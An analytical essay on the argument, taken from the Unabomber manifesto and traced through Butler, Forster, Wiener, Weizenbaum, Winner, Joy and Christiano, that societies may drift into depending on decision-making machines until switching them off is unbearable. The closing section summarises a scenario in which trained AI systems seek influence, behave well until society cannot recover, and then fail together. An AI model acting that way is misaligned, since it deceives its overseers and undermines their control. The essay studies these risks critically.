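# Dependence on machines in complex decisions and the loss of the ability to switch them off

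## The Unabomber's passage and the argument it contains

Machines now make many decisions that people used to make, and some of those decisions are too complex for anyone to work through by hand. One worry is that people may come to depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would cause more harm than people could bear, even though the off switch still works and they still have the right to use it. (An *off switch* is any means by which people can stop a system, such as a button, a command, a power cut or a legal order.) This could happen without anyone planning or wanting it, and without the machines resisting. The better-known fear about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a machine with goals of its own will resist being shut down.

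The best-known statement of the worry is in paragraphs 171 to 174 of the manifesto *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995). FC was Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who attacked strangers with bombs for 17 years and whom the FBI called the Unabomber. The core of his argument fits into a single paragraph and leaves out a step.

### How the text got into print

Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16 and later taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. After resigning, he bought a plot outside Lincoln, Montana, in 1971 and built a one-room cabin there without plumbing or electricity. Between 1978 and 1995 he carried out 16 bombings. His bombs killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer rental store, Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, a lobbyist for the timber industry. They injured 23 other people, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Ted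 Kaczynski, known as the 'Unabomber,' has died in prison* (2023).

In June 1995 the Unabomber sent his 35,000-word text to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. He promised to stop killing if either paper printed it within 90 days and threatened to send another bomb if neither did. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh recommended publication. The papers split the cost of an eight-page section, which the *Post* included in all 850,000 copies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*. Arthur Sulzberger Jr., publisher of the *New York Times*, reasoned that the papers had made a good bargain if the bomber kept his word and had lost some newsprint if he didn't. Robert Blackmore, a retired journalism professor, called the decision "giving in to blackmail".

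According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), the investigators also hoped that a reader would recognise the author. Linda Patrik, Kaczynski's sister-in-law, already suspected him, and she persuaded her husband David, who knew his brother's style, to read the text. Their tip led to Kaczynski's arrest on April 3, 1996. He pleaded guilty in January 1998 and died in prison in June 2023.

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, grants that discussing a text whose author killed people to get it noticed risks rewarding violence. He argues, however, that the text is already famous, and that the worst situation is one in which many people know it and nobody criticises it carefully. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, a study of Kaczynski's journals and letters, counts translations into more than a dozen languages and admirers from anarchists to neo-fascists.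 Fleming also disputes the common view that the manifesto is a symptom of madness. A psychiatrist who interviewed Kaczynski in prison diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, but Fleming finds little evidence of delusions and treats him as a terrorist with a political ideology. The diagnosis hardly matters for the argument about machines, because readers can check its steps without trusting Kaczynski.

### A fork and a drift

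In paragraph 171 of the FC text, Kaczynski supposes that industrial society survives its present troubles. In paragraph 172 he also supposes that computer scientists build machines able to do everything better than people can, so large organised systems of machines do all the work. He then sees two possibilities. People could let the machines make all their own decisions without oversight, or they could keep control over the machines.

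Kaczynski expects little good if people keep control of the machines. The ordinary person might still control a car or a personal computer, but a tiny elite would run the large systems. Since nobody would need human labour, the elite would have no use for everyone else. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, and a milder one might reduce the birth rate until the rest died out. A kind-hearted elite would meet people's physical needs, give them hobbies, and treat anyone who became dissatisfied as ill. Kaczynski compares people living under this last elite to domestic animals.

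In paragraph 173, Kaczynski considers machines that make all the decisions. He starts from the objection that the human race would never be foolish enough to hand all its power to machines. He agrees that people would not do so deliberately, and he also denies that the machines would seize power. He predicts that people will "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they have no practical choice but to accept whatever the machines decide. As society grows more complex and machines grow more intelligent, people will let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Eventually, the decisions that keep the system running will be too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines will then be in effective control, and people will be unable to turn them off because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

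The two possibilities are less separate than Kaczynski makes them look. His elite keeps control of the large systems, but nothing in the passage prevents the elite from drifting into the same dependence as everyone else. Its members would also hand over decisions that machines make better and lose track of how those decisions fit together. They would own the machines and live more comfortably, but if they could not do without the machines, they would be in much the same position as everyone else. Paragraph 173 therefore applies to both possibilities.

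He also assumes that machines will surpass people at everything, which his argument does not need. The drift into dependence requires only that machines make better decisions than people in some field where stopping them would do great harm, such as running a power grid. This weaker claim can come true one field at a time, without general superintelligence, and it is easier to test because such fields already exist.

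### The car, and the road that runs one way

Kaczynski had explained some forty paragraphs earlier, in 127 to 129, why people would drift into dependence rather than look ahead and stop. His example was the car. At first, cars let their owners travel faster and farther without taking anything from people who preferred to walk. As cars became numerous, governments had to regulate them, drivers took on licences, insurance and monthly payments, and walkers had to wait at traffic lights. More important for his argument, homes moved so far from jobs and shops that most people could no longer walk to the places they had to reach.

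Each person who buys a car makes a sensible choice, but together these choices rearrange the city and leave the next person with less choice about owning one, even though nobody decided that everyone must. Kaczynski concludes more generally that a technology introduced as an option "does not necessarily REMAIN optional". In paragraph 156 of the FC text he applies the same reasoning to schooling. If most parents put their children through a programme that makes them keen to study, a parent who refuses will raise a child who cannot compete for jobs, so hardly any parent can refuse. The reasoning also applies to handing decisions to machines, since a firm that lets software set its prices may start a change that leaves its competitors little choice but to do the same.

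In paragraph 128, Kaczynski explains why resistance comes too late. Each advance looks desirable when people judge it alone, and he says it would have been absurd to oppose the telephone. The loss appears only when the advances are taken together, and nobody gets to vote on them as a whole. He adds in paragraph 159 that people would fight an attempt to impose control all at once, but will not effectively resist a long series of small advances.

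In paragraph 129 Kaczynski goes further and claims that technological progress "marches in only one direction". Once people have an innovation, they usually come to depend on it and can never do without it again unless something more advanced replaces it. This claim is too strong. Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and no faster airliner took its place, so a society can go back to a slower machine. But hardly anybody had arranged their life or business around supersonic flight, which suggests that people's dependence on a technology, rather than technology itself, makes it hard to give up. Kaczynski's exception also means that people could remain dependent on machines in general without being stuck with any particular one, provided they can always replace it with a better one.

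Kaczynski also distinguishes the dependence of individuals on a technology from that of "the system as a whole", which is easy to confuse with it. His own life shows how much the two can differ. He left and lived in Montana on a few hundred dollars a year, some of it from his brother, and his departure hardly affected other people. A city cannot do the same, because its food, water and wages all pass through the same systems, and a person who might manage alone still depends on neighbours who could not.

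### The argument in five steps

Taken out of the manifesto and put in order, the argument runs:

1. People hand over decisions to machines because the machines decide better.
2. The decisions become too complex for people to make or check.
3. People lose the means to take over.
4. Stopping the machines would cost more than people will bear.
5. So the machines are in effective control.

Steps 1 and 2 follow paragraph 173 closely, except for the words "or check" in step 2, which fix a small gap in the argument. Kaczynski writes only that people will be unable to make the decisions intelligently, but many people who cannot solve a sudoku can easily check whether someone else has solved it. If people could still check the machines' answers, they could reject the bad ones and keep a good deal of control.

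Step 3 is added here because the passage leaves it implicit. The passage moves straight from decisions that are too complex for people to machines that people cannot turn off, but the second does not follow from the first. Chess programs choose moves that no grandmaster can match or fully explain, yet anyone can close such a program without harm. Complexity makes stopping harmful only where the work has to continue and nobody else can do it. That may happen because the people who once knew how have retired or fallen out of practice, an organisation has scrapped the old equipment, or the work has outgrown the old methods. A hospital that let software plan its operating lists, but kept staff who drew them up by hand one day a month, could satisfy steps 1 and 2 for decades without reaching step 3.

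Step 4 replaces Kaczynski's word "suicide" with a milder condition. People will leave a machine running if they expect that stopping it would do more harm than whatever the machine is doing wrong. They can reach the same conclusion every time they compare the two, even as the harm from the machine slowly grows. The milder condition is also easier to meet and to measure, since a regulator can more easily estimate the losses from a day without a payment system than those from the suicide of a civilisation.

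Step 5, the claim of effective control, comes last here, although Kaczynski makes it before he mentions the off switch. The order matters because the machines' control is supposed to result from the harm that switching them off would do. If people could stop the machines without much harm, the machines would only be very capable tools.

The argument does not assume that technology is bad. Moen's main complaint about Kaczynski is that he counts only the harms of technology and leaves out gains such as a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. The complaint is fair and weakens the case for tearing down industrial society, but it does not undermine the five steps. A favorable view of technology makes the argument stronger, because step 1 is that the machines decide better, and step 4 depends on the benefits being large, since people lose little by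 stopping a machine that does them little good.

### Reliance, dependence and control

The steps of the argument require precise meanings for a few words that people use loosely in everyday speech. *Reliance* means using a machine for a task that people could still do another way without serious difficulty. Friends who split a restaurant bill with a phone are relying on it, but if the battery dies, they can work out the shares on paper. *Dependence* is reliance that cannot be ended quickly without serious loss, as with Kaczynski's car owner. A family that lives twenty miles from work, with no bus, could move house or change jobs within a year, but if they lost the car tonight, they would start losing wages tomorrow.

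*Essential dependence* is stronger, because ending it would do more harm than almost anything the machine is likely to do. A patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator is in this position. The doctors could unplug the ventilator, and it may be injuring the patient's lungs, but they adjust the settings and leave it on. In his claim about suicide, Kaczynski predicts that whole societies will come to depend on decision-making machines in this way.

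People can go from relying on a machine to depending on it without any change in the machine. For example, diners who use a phone to split a restaurant bill would depend on it if none of them had ever learned to divide, even though the phone would be the same.

Economics has a well-developed model for the passage's point about control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. Shareholders have rights over a board of directors but little influence on it, and the board in turn may defer to the executives it is supposed to supervise. Aghion and Tirole explain this gap by differences in information. A boss always has the right to overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less will sensibly approve what the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something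 worse.

In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects. The boss spends effort, at a cost g(E), to get a probability E of learning what each project is worth. The subordinate learns the same facts with probability e. When the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. When only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests fit hers. When neither knows anything, they do nothing and gain nothing. The boss can therefore expect

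u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The subordinate in effect decides in a share (1 − E)·e of all cases. Suppose the boss learns the facts in 5 percent of cases (E = 0.05) and the subordinate in 95 percent (e = 0.95). The subordinate then decides about 90 percent of the time, though the boss keeps the right to overrule every decision. Aghion and Tirole list circumstances that shift real authority to the subordinate, including a boss with too much to supervise and decisions too urgent to investigate. Both apply to a person overseeing a fast machine.

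Their model leaves out dependence. The uninformed boss can always do nothing, for a payoff of zero, so she approves a proposal only if she expects some good from it. If doing nothing instead brings a loss, L, because the work cannot stop, she will approve any proposal she expects to be less bad than L, including proposals from a subordinate whose aims fit hers poorly. The larger L is, the worse the proposals she will approve. In Kaczynski's scenario, stopping would be suicide, so people would approve nearly any proposal.

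*Formal control* is the legal right and the technical means to stop or overrule a system. *Effective control* is formal control that people have the knowledge, time and alternatives to use. An outside examiner who first sees a doctoral thesis when it is finished has formal control because she can fail it, but Aghion and Tirole observe that examiners who wait that long usually have to accept what they get. An examiner has effective control if she has followed the work from the first draft, has a month to read it, and can send it back for another term without seriously harming the student. Step 5 means that people keep formal control but lose effective control, so the machines' decisions stand.

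### Why the remedy does not follow

Kaczynski concluded that people should bring down industrial society. He wanted revolutionaries to aggravate its crises and, once it collapsed, to destroy the factories and burn the technical books so that nobody could rebuild it. In paragraph 179 he wrote that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system" and take the consequences.

In paragraph 167 of the FC text, Kaczynski admits that if the breakdown is sudden, many people will die, because the world's population can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. Six paragraphs later, he gives the same consequence as the reason people will be unable to turn the machines off. If people cannot accept mass death, his revolution is also impossible. If they can accept it, they could turn the machines off, and paragraph 173 gives no reason to say that the machines are in control.

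He offers three defences. The first is that the revolution can succeed only if the system is already failing, and that a later collapse would be bigger, so hastening it may save lives. This works only if a collapse is coming anyway, but in paragraph 162 he says that the system will probably survive if it gets enough control over human behaviour in time, and the scenario in paragraphs 171 to 174 assumes that it has survived. The second is that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life. He writes that this is true "to many of us", but the people who starved would include a great many who had never agreed. The third is that the system's survival may bring as much suffering as its collapse, a claim for which he relies on the one-sided accounts that Moen criticises.

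The best reply on Kaczynski's behalf is that dependence deepens, so stopping would do more harm every year and would do the least harm now. That does follow from the five steps. But if the amount of harm is still changing, people can also try to reduce it by keeping other ways of doing the work in good order, training staff who could take over, and refusing to hand over the decisions that would be hardest to take back. Kaczynski dismisses such measures in paragraph 133 because he thinks every law and custom eventually breaks down, while technology stays. He supports this sweeping prediction about institutions mainly with the remark that environmental laws had recently begun to crumble.

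Critics saw the contradiction early. Michael Weinstein, a political scientist at Purdue University, pointed out that most people could not survive for long in the pre-industrial society that Kaczynski wanted. David Watson, who shared much of Kaczynski's hostility to industry, made the criticism more sharply in "The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society" (1996), an essay he wrote as T. Fulano for the Detroit anarchist paper *Fifth Estate*. He quoted the line about suicide and answered that people are already dependent, and that "it is precisely this suicide that the Unabomber advocates". He compared the plan to the economic "shock therapy" that a consultant recommends from an air-conditioned high-rise, at no risk to himself.

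Watson was criticizing the remedy, but his objection also counts against a quick reading of the argument, in which dependence alone puts machines in control. If people in 1996 already depended on industry for their lives, then step 4 was already true of many machines, and it would be odd to say that those machines were in control. Stopping every tractor in the world would have caused a famine, but a farmer who cannot do without a tractor still chooses what to plant. Dependence gives a machine control only where the machine also makes the choices and people can no longer tell whether it is making them well.

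## Other versions of the warning, from Samuel Butler to Bill Joy

In an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper, Samuel Butler, an English writer then running a sheep farm in New Zealand, warned that dependence on machines leads directly to servitude. Between then and 1977, a novelist, a mathematician, a computer scientist and a political theorist published similar warnings. Each gave a different reason why people might be unable to stop a machine in time, or at all.

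### A population that steam had fed

Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to levers, clocks and steam engines. Butler wrote that machines descend from simpler machines, and that people do the work of natural selection by building more of the useful ones. He expected machines to succeed humanity as the ruling race because engineers kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He thought people would then live as horses and dogs do, and that the machines would probably treat them kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them.

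Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone thought this impossible, it proved that "the mischief is already done" and that people had made a race of beings they could not destroy. Butler goes directly from step 4 of the argument to step 5, although a steam engine, like a tractor, made no choices for the people who depended on it.

Butler worked the idea out more fully in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). It is set in a country that destroyed most of its machines centuries before the narrator arrives, after a professor wrote a treatise against them. The treatise fills three chapters, *The Book of the Machines* and two continuations headed *The Machines*. The professor fears how fast machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to restrain them while they still can.

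He accepts step 1, saying that calculating engines do sums faster and more correctly than any prize student and that people turn to a machine wherever they need precision. He answers the objection that people can always scrap a machine that stops serving them by saying that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He says humanity would be extinct in six weeks if every machine vanished at once, down to the last knife, lever and rag of clothing, along with all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food.

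The thought experiment is weak evidence that machines have recently taken charge. It takes away things people have needed since the Stone Age, along with the knowledge to replace them, so the result would have been much the same in any century.

The professor makes a better argument in the last chapter of *The Machines*, where he considers the loss of steam power alone. People would be worse off than before steam, because their numbers had grown with its help. It would be as though the population had suddenly doubled with no extra food. The census counted 8.9 million people in England and Wales in 1801 and 22.7 million in 1871. Steam was only one cause of that growth, but by 1871 much of the country's food and coal travelled by steam.

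Butler's main addition to the five steps is that a society grows around a machine until the old methods could no longer support it, even if everyone still remembered them. Step 3, the loss of the means to take over, can therefore happen without anyone forgetting anything. The *shutdown cost*, the total loss to everyone who relies on a system when it is stopped, can also keep rising while the machine stays the same.

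Butler's best remark about control comes in a digression on free will. A train driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but "he can only please to do so at certain points" that other people have chosen, or when something blocks the line. He formally controls the engine but has very little effective control over it. His employers constrain him, rather than the engine, because they write the timetable and pay his wages. *The Machines* therefore describes people using a machine to control another person, which is closer to Kaczynski's scenario of an elite in control than to his scenario of machines in control.

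The professor's remedy is to destroy as many machines as people can spare. He admits that this will cause great suffering, but expects a later rebellion to cause more. In Butler's story, the remedy leads to a civil war that kills half the population, and the side that opposes machines invents new weapons to win. After much bargaining, the victors abolish all machinery introduced in the previous 271 years and treat further invention as a crime. But the professor's remedy leaves in place the machines that people cannot do without, and these should worry him most.

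One Erewhonian writer answers him that machines are detachable limbs, an argument Butler had tried out in a second newspaper article. He says a spade lengthens the arm, a pocketbook holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred passengers own together. Dependence on machines would not be a sign of servitude, since nobody thinks a man's legs govern him just because he cannot walk without them. The argument works well for spades and trains, which go where people send them, but it is weak for a machine that makes choices, because a leg that picked its own destination would govern its owner to some extent.

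### Nobody to mend it, and no time to judge it

Butler assumed that people would go on looking after their machines competently, but the English novelist E. M. Forster did not. In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation at the touch of a button. The people who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, and every part still has an attendant who knows the job, but nobody could run or rebuild the whole. The better an attendant knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's.

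People in the story also give up their *fallback*, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that do the work when a system is off. They believe the air on the surface will kill them, and anyone who goes up needs a respirator. Fashionable thinkers consider such trips vulgar, so the authorities abolish respirators, and hardly anyone objects. The loss does no harm until the Machine fails, when crowds on the railway platforms scream for respirators that no longer exist.

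The failure begins with small faults. Sighing noises spoil the music, the fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward their complaints, and after a while they stop noticing the faults. Then the beds fail to appear, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. At the height of the crisis, the people of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France.

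Forster says little about step 1, since his Machine mostly supplies comforts and seldom decides anything better than a person would. Nobody in the story tries to switch the Machine off. It stops by itself, a possibility Kaczynski does not consider in his paragraph about dependence. People who could not survive switching a machine off could not survive its breakdown, so they have reason to keep a fallback even if they trust the machine completely. A story is no evidence of how often such breakdowns happen, and Forster made this one worse by giving the whole world a single Machine. A society with many machines and many owners would be more likely to lose them one at a time. Even in Forster's story, there are survivors living on the surface whom the Machine never fed.

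In Forster's story people have years to see the trouble coming, but the American mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines that would leave them no time. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, while those of 1960 could also do some thinking. He wanted people to give up the comfortable belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it.

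His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, then plays the move with the highest score. The learning program paused from time to time to review its past games, worked out which weights would best have distinguished its wins from its losses, and continued with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had written all its rules but no longer had an effective understanding of how it chose its moves.

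Wiener conceded that people can perhaps understand any machine they build if they have long enough. But the machine may have finished its work by then, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner learns six months late that he should have stopped, and goes bankrupt with a mountain of bottles that nobody will buy.

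The owner could have stopped the factory, and stopping it would have saved him money, but he did not find out in time that he should. Wiener therefore describes a loss of effective control that does not involve steps 3 and 4. The remedy is also different, because a weekly sales report would have rescued the owner, whereas the people in Kaczynski's scenario might know exactly what was going wrong and still not dare to stop it.

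Wiener also observed that a slave owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. A clever Greek slave must often have managed his duller Roman master. Aghion and Tirole make much the same point about bosses and subordinates with their model. Wiener concluded that when a machine is too fast to interrupt, people must be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they have given it is the one they want. For instance, a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points under the rules of the game but lose the country.

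### Systems that cannot lose a part

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped create the kind of dependence he later warned about. *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) reports that he designed the first computerised banking system before he joined the university. He then wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and people's reaction to it moved him to write a book. He had already made fun of essays that open with the good computers have done, and often claim that society would have collapsed without them, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972).

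Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) gave his serious answer to that claim. He denied that banks, manufacturers and governments had needed computers to survive the growth of their paperwork after the Second World War. He thought they could have found other ways to cope, perhaps by reforming or decentralising. Computers let them carry on as before, and they then rebuilt their work around the machines until they could not do without them. The technology writer Nicholas Carr, in *Eliza's world*, quotes Weizenbaum's argument that a computer becomes indispensable once it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". Weizenbaum admitted that this is almost a tautology, but he thought it worth stating because people forget that bringing in a computer may be a commitment they cannot undo.

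His account does not need step 1. People who hand work to a machine to avoid an awkward reorganisation end up just as dependent on it as people who do so because it decides better. "Cannot undo" is too strong, since banks do replace old computer systems, slowly and at great expense. But a bank that needs several years to replace a system still depends on it in the meantime.

A later chapter of Weizenbaum's book deals with programs that nobody understands. Teams write a large program over many years, members leave, and others patch it, until no one knows all the rules in it. Weizenbaum concluded that nobody can say by what criteria such a program reaches its decisions, or dares to change it much, because a change might bring down the whole system, perhaps for good. He quoted Wiener's remark that criticism of a machine may come too late and wrote that this had long since become reality.

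The second consequence connects a program's complexity with the harm of shutting it down, which Kaczynski's passage does not do. People can remove a bad rule from a program they understand and keep the rest, but if they don't understand the program, every correction risks a shutdown, so they leave even known faults in place. Step 2 then makes step 4 more likely, even if the program was never very clever.

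Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, approached the same problem through politics in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He asked what people could mean when they say that technology is out of control, given that machines have no will. He answered partly that technologies depend on one another, as cars depend on roads, fuel and repair shops, so taking one away disrupts the rest. He also argued that as systems grow, each person understands a smaller share of what keeps them alive. Automation often adds to this ignorance by replacing an office full of people, whose work anyone could watch, with equipment whose workings are hidden. He called the overall result *drift*, eighteen years before Kaczynski used the word.

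Winner's most useful idea here is *reverse adaptation*, in which people change their aims to suit the means they have. A school might buy a machine to mark tests, find that it can mark only multiple-choice questions, and gradually come to see right answers to those questions as the purpose of teaching. This weakens step 1, because people who have learned to want what the machine produces will find that it decides well. Their satisfaction is then poor evidence that it serves their original aims.

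He also suggested a test in which a group of people would agree to disconnect some technology for a limited time and study what they missed and what they could do without. He called this a kind of Luddism, after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, but its purpose was knowledge. Unlike Butler's scenario of vanishing machines, the test would measure a real dependence one machine at a time, and people could stop it if it went badly. It would not work for the cases that matter most in this argument, though, because nobody can responsibly disconnect a city's water supply for a week.

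### Kaczynski's passage in a hotel bar

Many technologists first met Kaczynski's version in a book by an optimist, Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that people would merge with robotic technology and become nearly immortal. It also reprinted Kaczynski's passage about dependence and the elite, and readers had to turn the page to learn who had written it. Kurzweil answered the manifesto by saying that there were too many people and too little nature left for anyone to go back. This is a sound answer to Kaczynski's call for revolution, but it is very close to what Butler's professor said about steam, and in giving it Kurzweil concedes step 4.

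Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a partial preprint that Kurzweil gave him in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) called the bombings "criminally insane" but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". He began showing the passage to friends and watching their reactions when they learned that Kaczynski had written it.

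Joy treated Kaczynski's passage as a warning about unintended consequences and compared it to the overuse of antibiotics, which has bred resistant bacteria. The comparison misses the passage's peculiar feature, which is that people lose control of the machines because they themselves change. The machines need not change or resist, as the bacteria did.

Most of Joy's article is about a different danger: he feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines would copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but one robot can become many, and that a small group with the right knowledge might start the process without rare materials or a large factory. Such a plague would kill even people who had never depended on the technology. Joy does share Kaczynski's view that many small advances, each sensible by itself, can add up to a great danger.

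He also thought that Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supported Kaczynski's argument. In the book *Robot* (1999), Moravec wrote that after the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argued, competing robot industries would bid up the price of matter and energy until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot industries and using the money to support people.

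Moravec's argument supports Kaczynski's less than Joy believed. In Moravec's account, people lose because robots outbid them, while in Kaczynski's they lose because they need the machines. But Moravec's way of protecting people, which is to support them with taxes from robot industries, would create the dependence his argument leaves out, because people would lose their income if they shut those industries down.

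Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with the computer designer Danny Hillis and brought up the passages that had disturbed him. Hillis replied, about the idea of people merging with robots, that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. The professor's opponents in Butler had given the same reply, saying that custom is powerful and that nobody will feel a sudden shock. They are probably right about how it would feel. But people can also get used to losing a skill or a fallback, as Forster's characters get used to the bath water, and if each loss is small, they have no particular moment to object.

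Joy proposed *relinquishment*, meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. Relinquishment has an advantage over Kaczynski's revolution because it stops a technology before people's lives depend on it. However, biological weapons were an easy case, because farms, banks and hospitals did not depend on them. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme after signing the convention. Joy acknowledged that his three technologies had large commercial uses, which would make agreement and inspection harder.

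### The reply that society adapts

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists" (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision for following each technology forward as though nothing else would change. They argued that governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements all redirect a technology as it develops. Genetically modified food, for example, had looked unstoppable until the public in Europe turned against it. They also pointed out that self-copying microscopic machines hardly existed outside theory, and that robots lacked the social life through which people learn to speak and use common sense.

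The point about robots has aged worst. Language models can now hold conversations and write software, and they learned to do so largely from text people wrote for one another, without having a social life of their own. The point about microscopic machines has held up much better. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build them would quite likely come within 20 years, but 26 years later nobody has built the kind he feared.

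Brown and Duguid's main objection, that society responds to new technology, has a mixed record. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, while farmers in North and South America kept planting them. This roughly fits their argument, since different societies redirected the same technology in different ways. The objection is still a good answer to Joy's fear of a technology that runs out of control on its own.

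Brown and Duguid showed that people are not passive, but this point is much less effective against the argument about dependence, because people make themselves dependent by adapting. Butler's population grew to a size that depended on the steam engine, Weizenbaum's banks rebuilt their work around the computer, and Winner's citizens adjusted their aims. Courts and governments can push back against a machine only while they can manage without it, and they may be among the first to adopt it.

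The table sets each author's own argument against the five steps.

| Author | 1. Machines decide better | 2. Too complex to make or check | 3. No means to take over | 4. Stopping costs too much | 5. Machines in effective control | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cost |
| Forster | No | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Skill |
| Wiener | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Speed |
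| Weizenbaum | No | Yes | In part | Yes | In part | Complexity |
| Winner | No | Yes | In part | Yes | In part | Complexity |
| Joy | No | In part | No | No | No | None of the four (self-copying) |

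## Why people hand over decisions one step at a time

Step 1 of the argument gives only one reason for handing decisions to machines, that the machines decide better. Weizenbaum's banks became dependent without that reason, and people can have others. A firm may hand over decisions because its competitors have done so. A person may do it because everything around them is now designed for machine use. The reason determines what would make people stop. Someone who wants better results will stop when the results get worse, but a firm under competitive pressure can't easily stop until its competitors do.

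### Better results, one task at a time

In the simplest case, people hand over decisions without any outside pressure. A manager compares a machine's choices with her own on one task, finds them better or quicker, and lets the machine take over. Later she does the same with another task. Each time, people still do the remaining tasks, so she never has to ask whether her office could manage without machines.

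Paul Christiano, then an OpenAI researcher working to make AI systems do what people intend, described a harder choice in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. As the AI improves, people give up more by refusing, so even cautious people have a growing reason to approve what they don't understand.

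Surveys of American workers show how far the handover has gone. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of workers who use generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code) for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026. The polling company Gallup (2026) found in August that 16 percent of employees used AI at work every day and 32 percent at least a few times a week. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 47 percent of employees said their organisation had brought in AI tools, up from 41 percent one quarter earlier.

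AI still takes up little of the working week. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, estimates that it accounted for 6.3 percent of all work hours in May, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The time saved is smaller but growing. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put it at 1.6 percent of work hours in early 2025 and 2.2 percent a year later.

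The St. Louis Fed's researchers also asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five used it for something. In fewer than 3 percent of tasks, though, such as reading documents for technical information, AI users were a majority of the workers who did the task. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newcomers did, as we would expect if people hand over work a piece at a time. But these surveys count any kind of help, and a lawyer who has AI summarise a contract may still decide for herself whether to sign it.

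### Better by what measure?

Whether a handover improves results depends on what people measure. Christiano (2019) built a scenario on this problem in *What failure looks like*. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. For example, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and a police force that relied on the reported number might lower it by suppressing complaints.

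At first, people notice such gaps and correct the measure. As the systems grow more complex, this also becomes too difficult, so people hand the task to machines that also pursue something measurable. Christiano does not expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. If one government slowed down alone, he thinks its country would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

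In the other half of the essay, some machines do resist. Training might produce systems that seek influence and make themselves useful to get it. They would behave well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. The argument about dependence doesn't require such machines, and one of Christiano's points here applies without them. He doubts that people could withstand such a failure unless they had already made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. People who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to make that effort.

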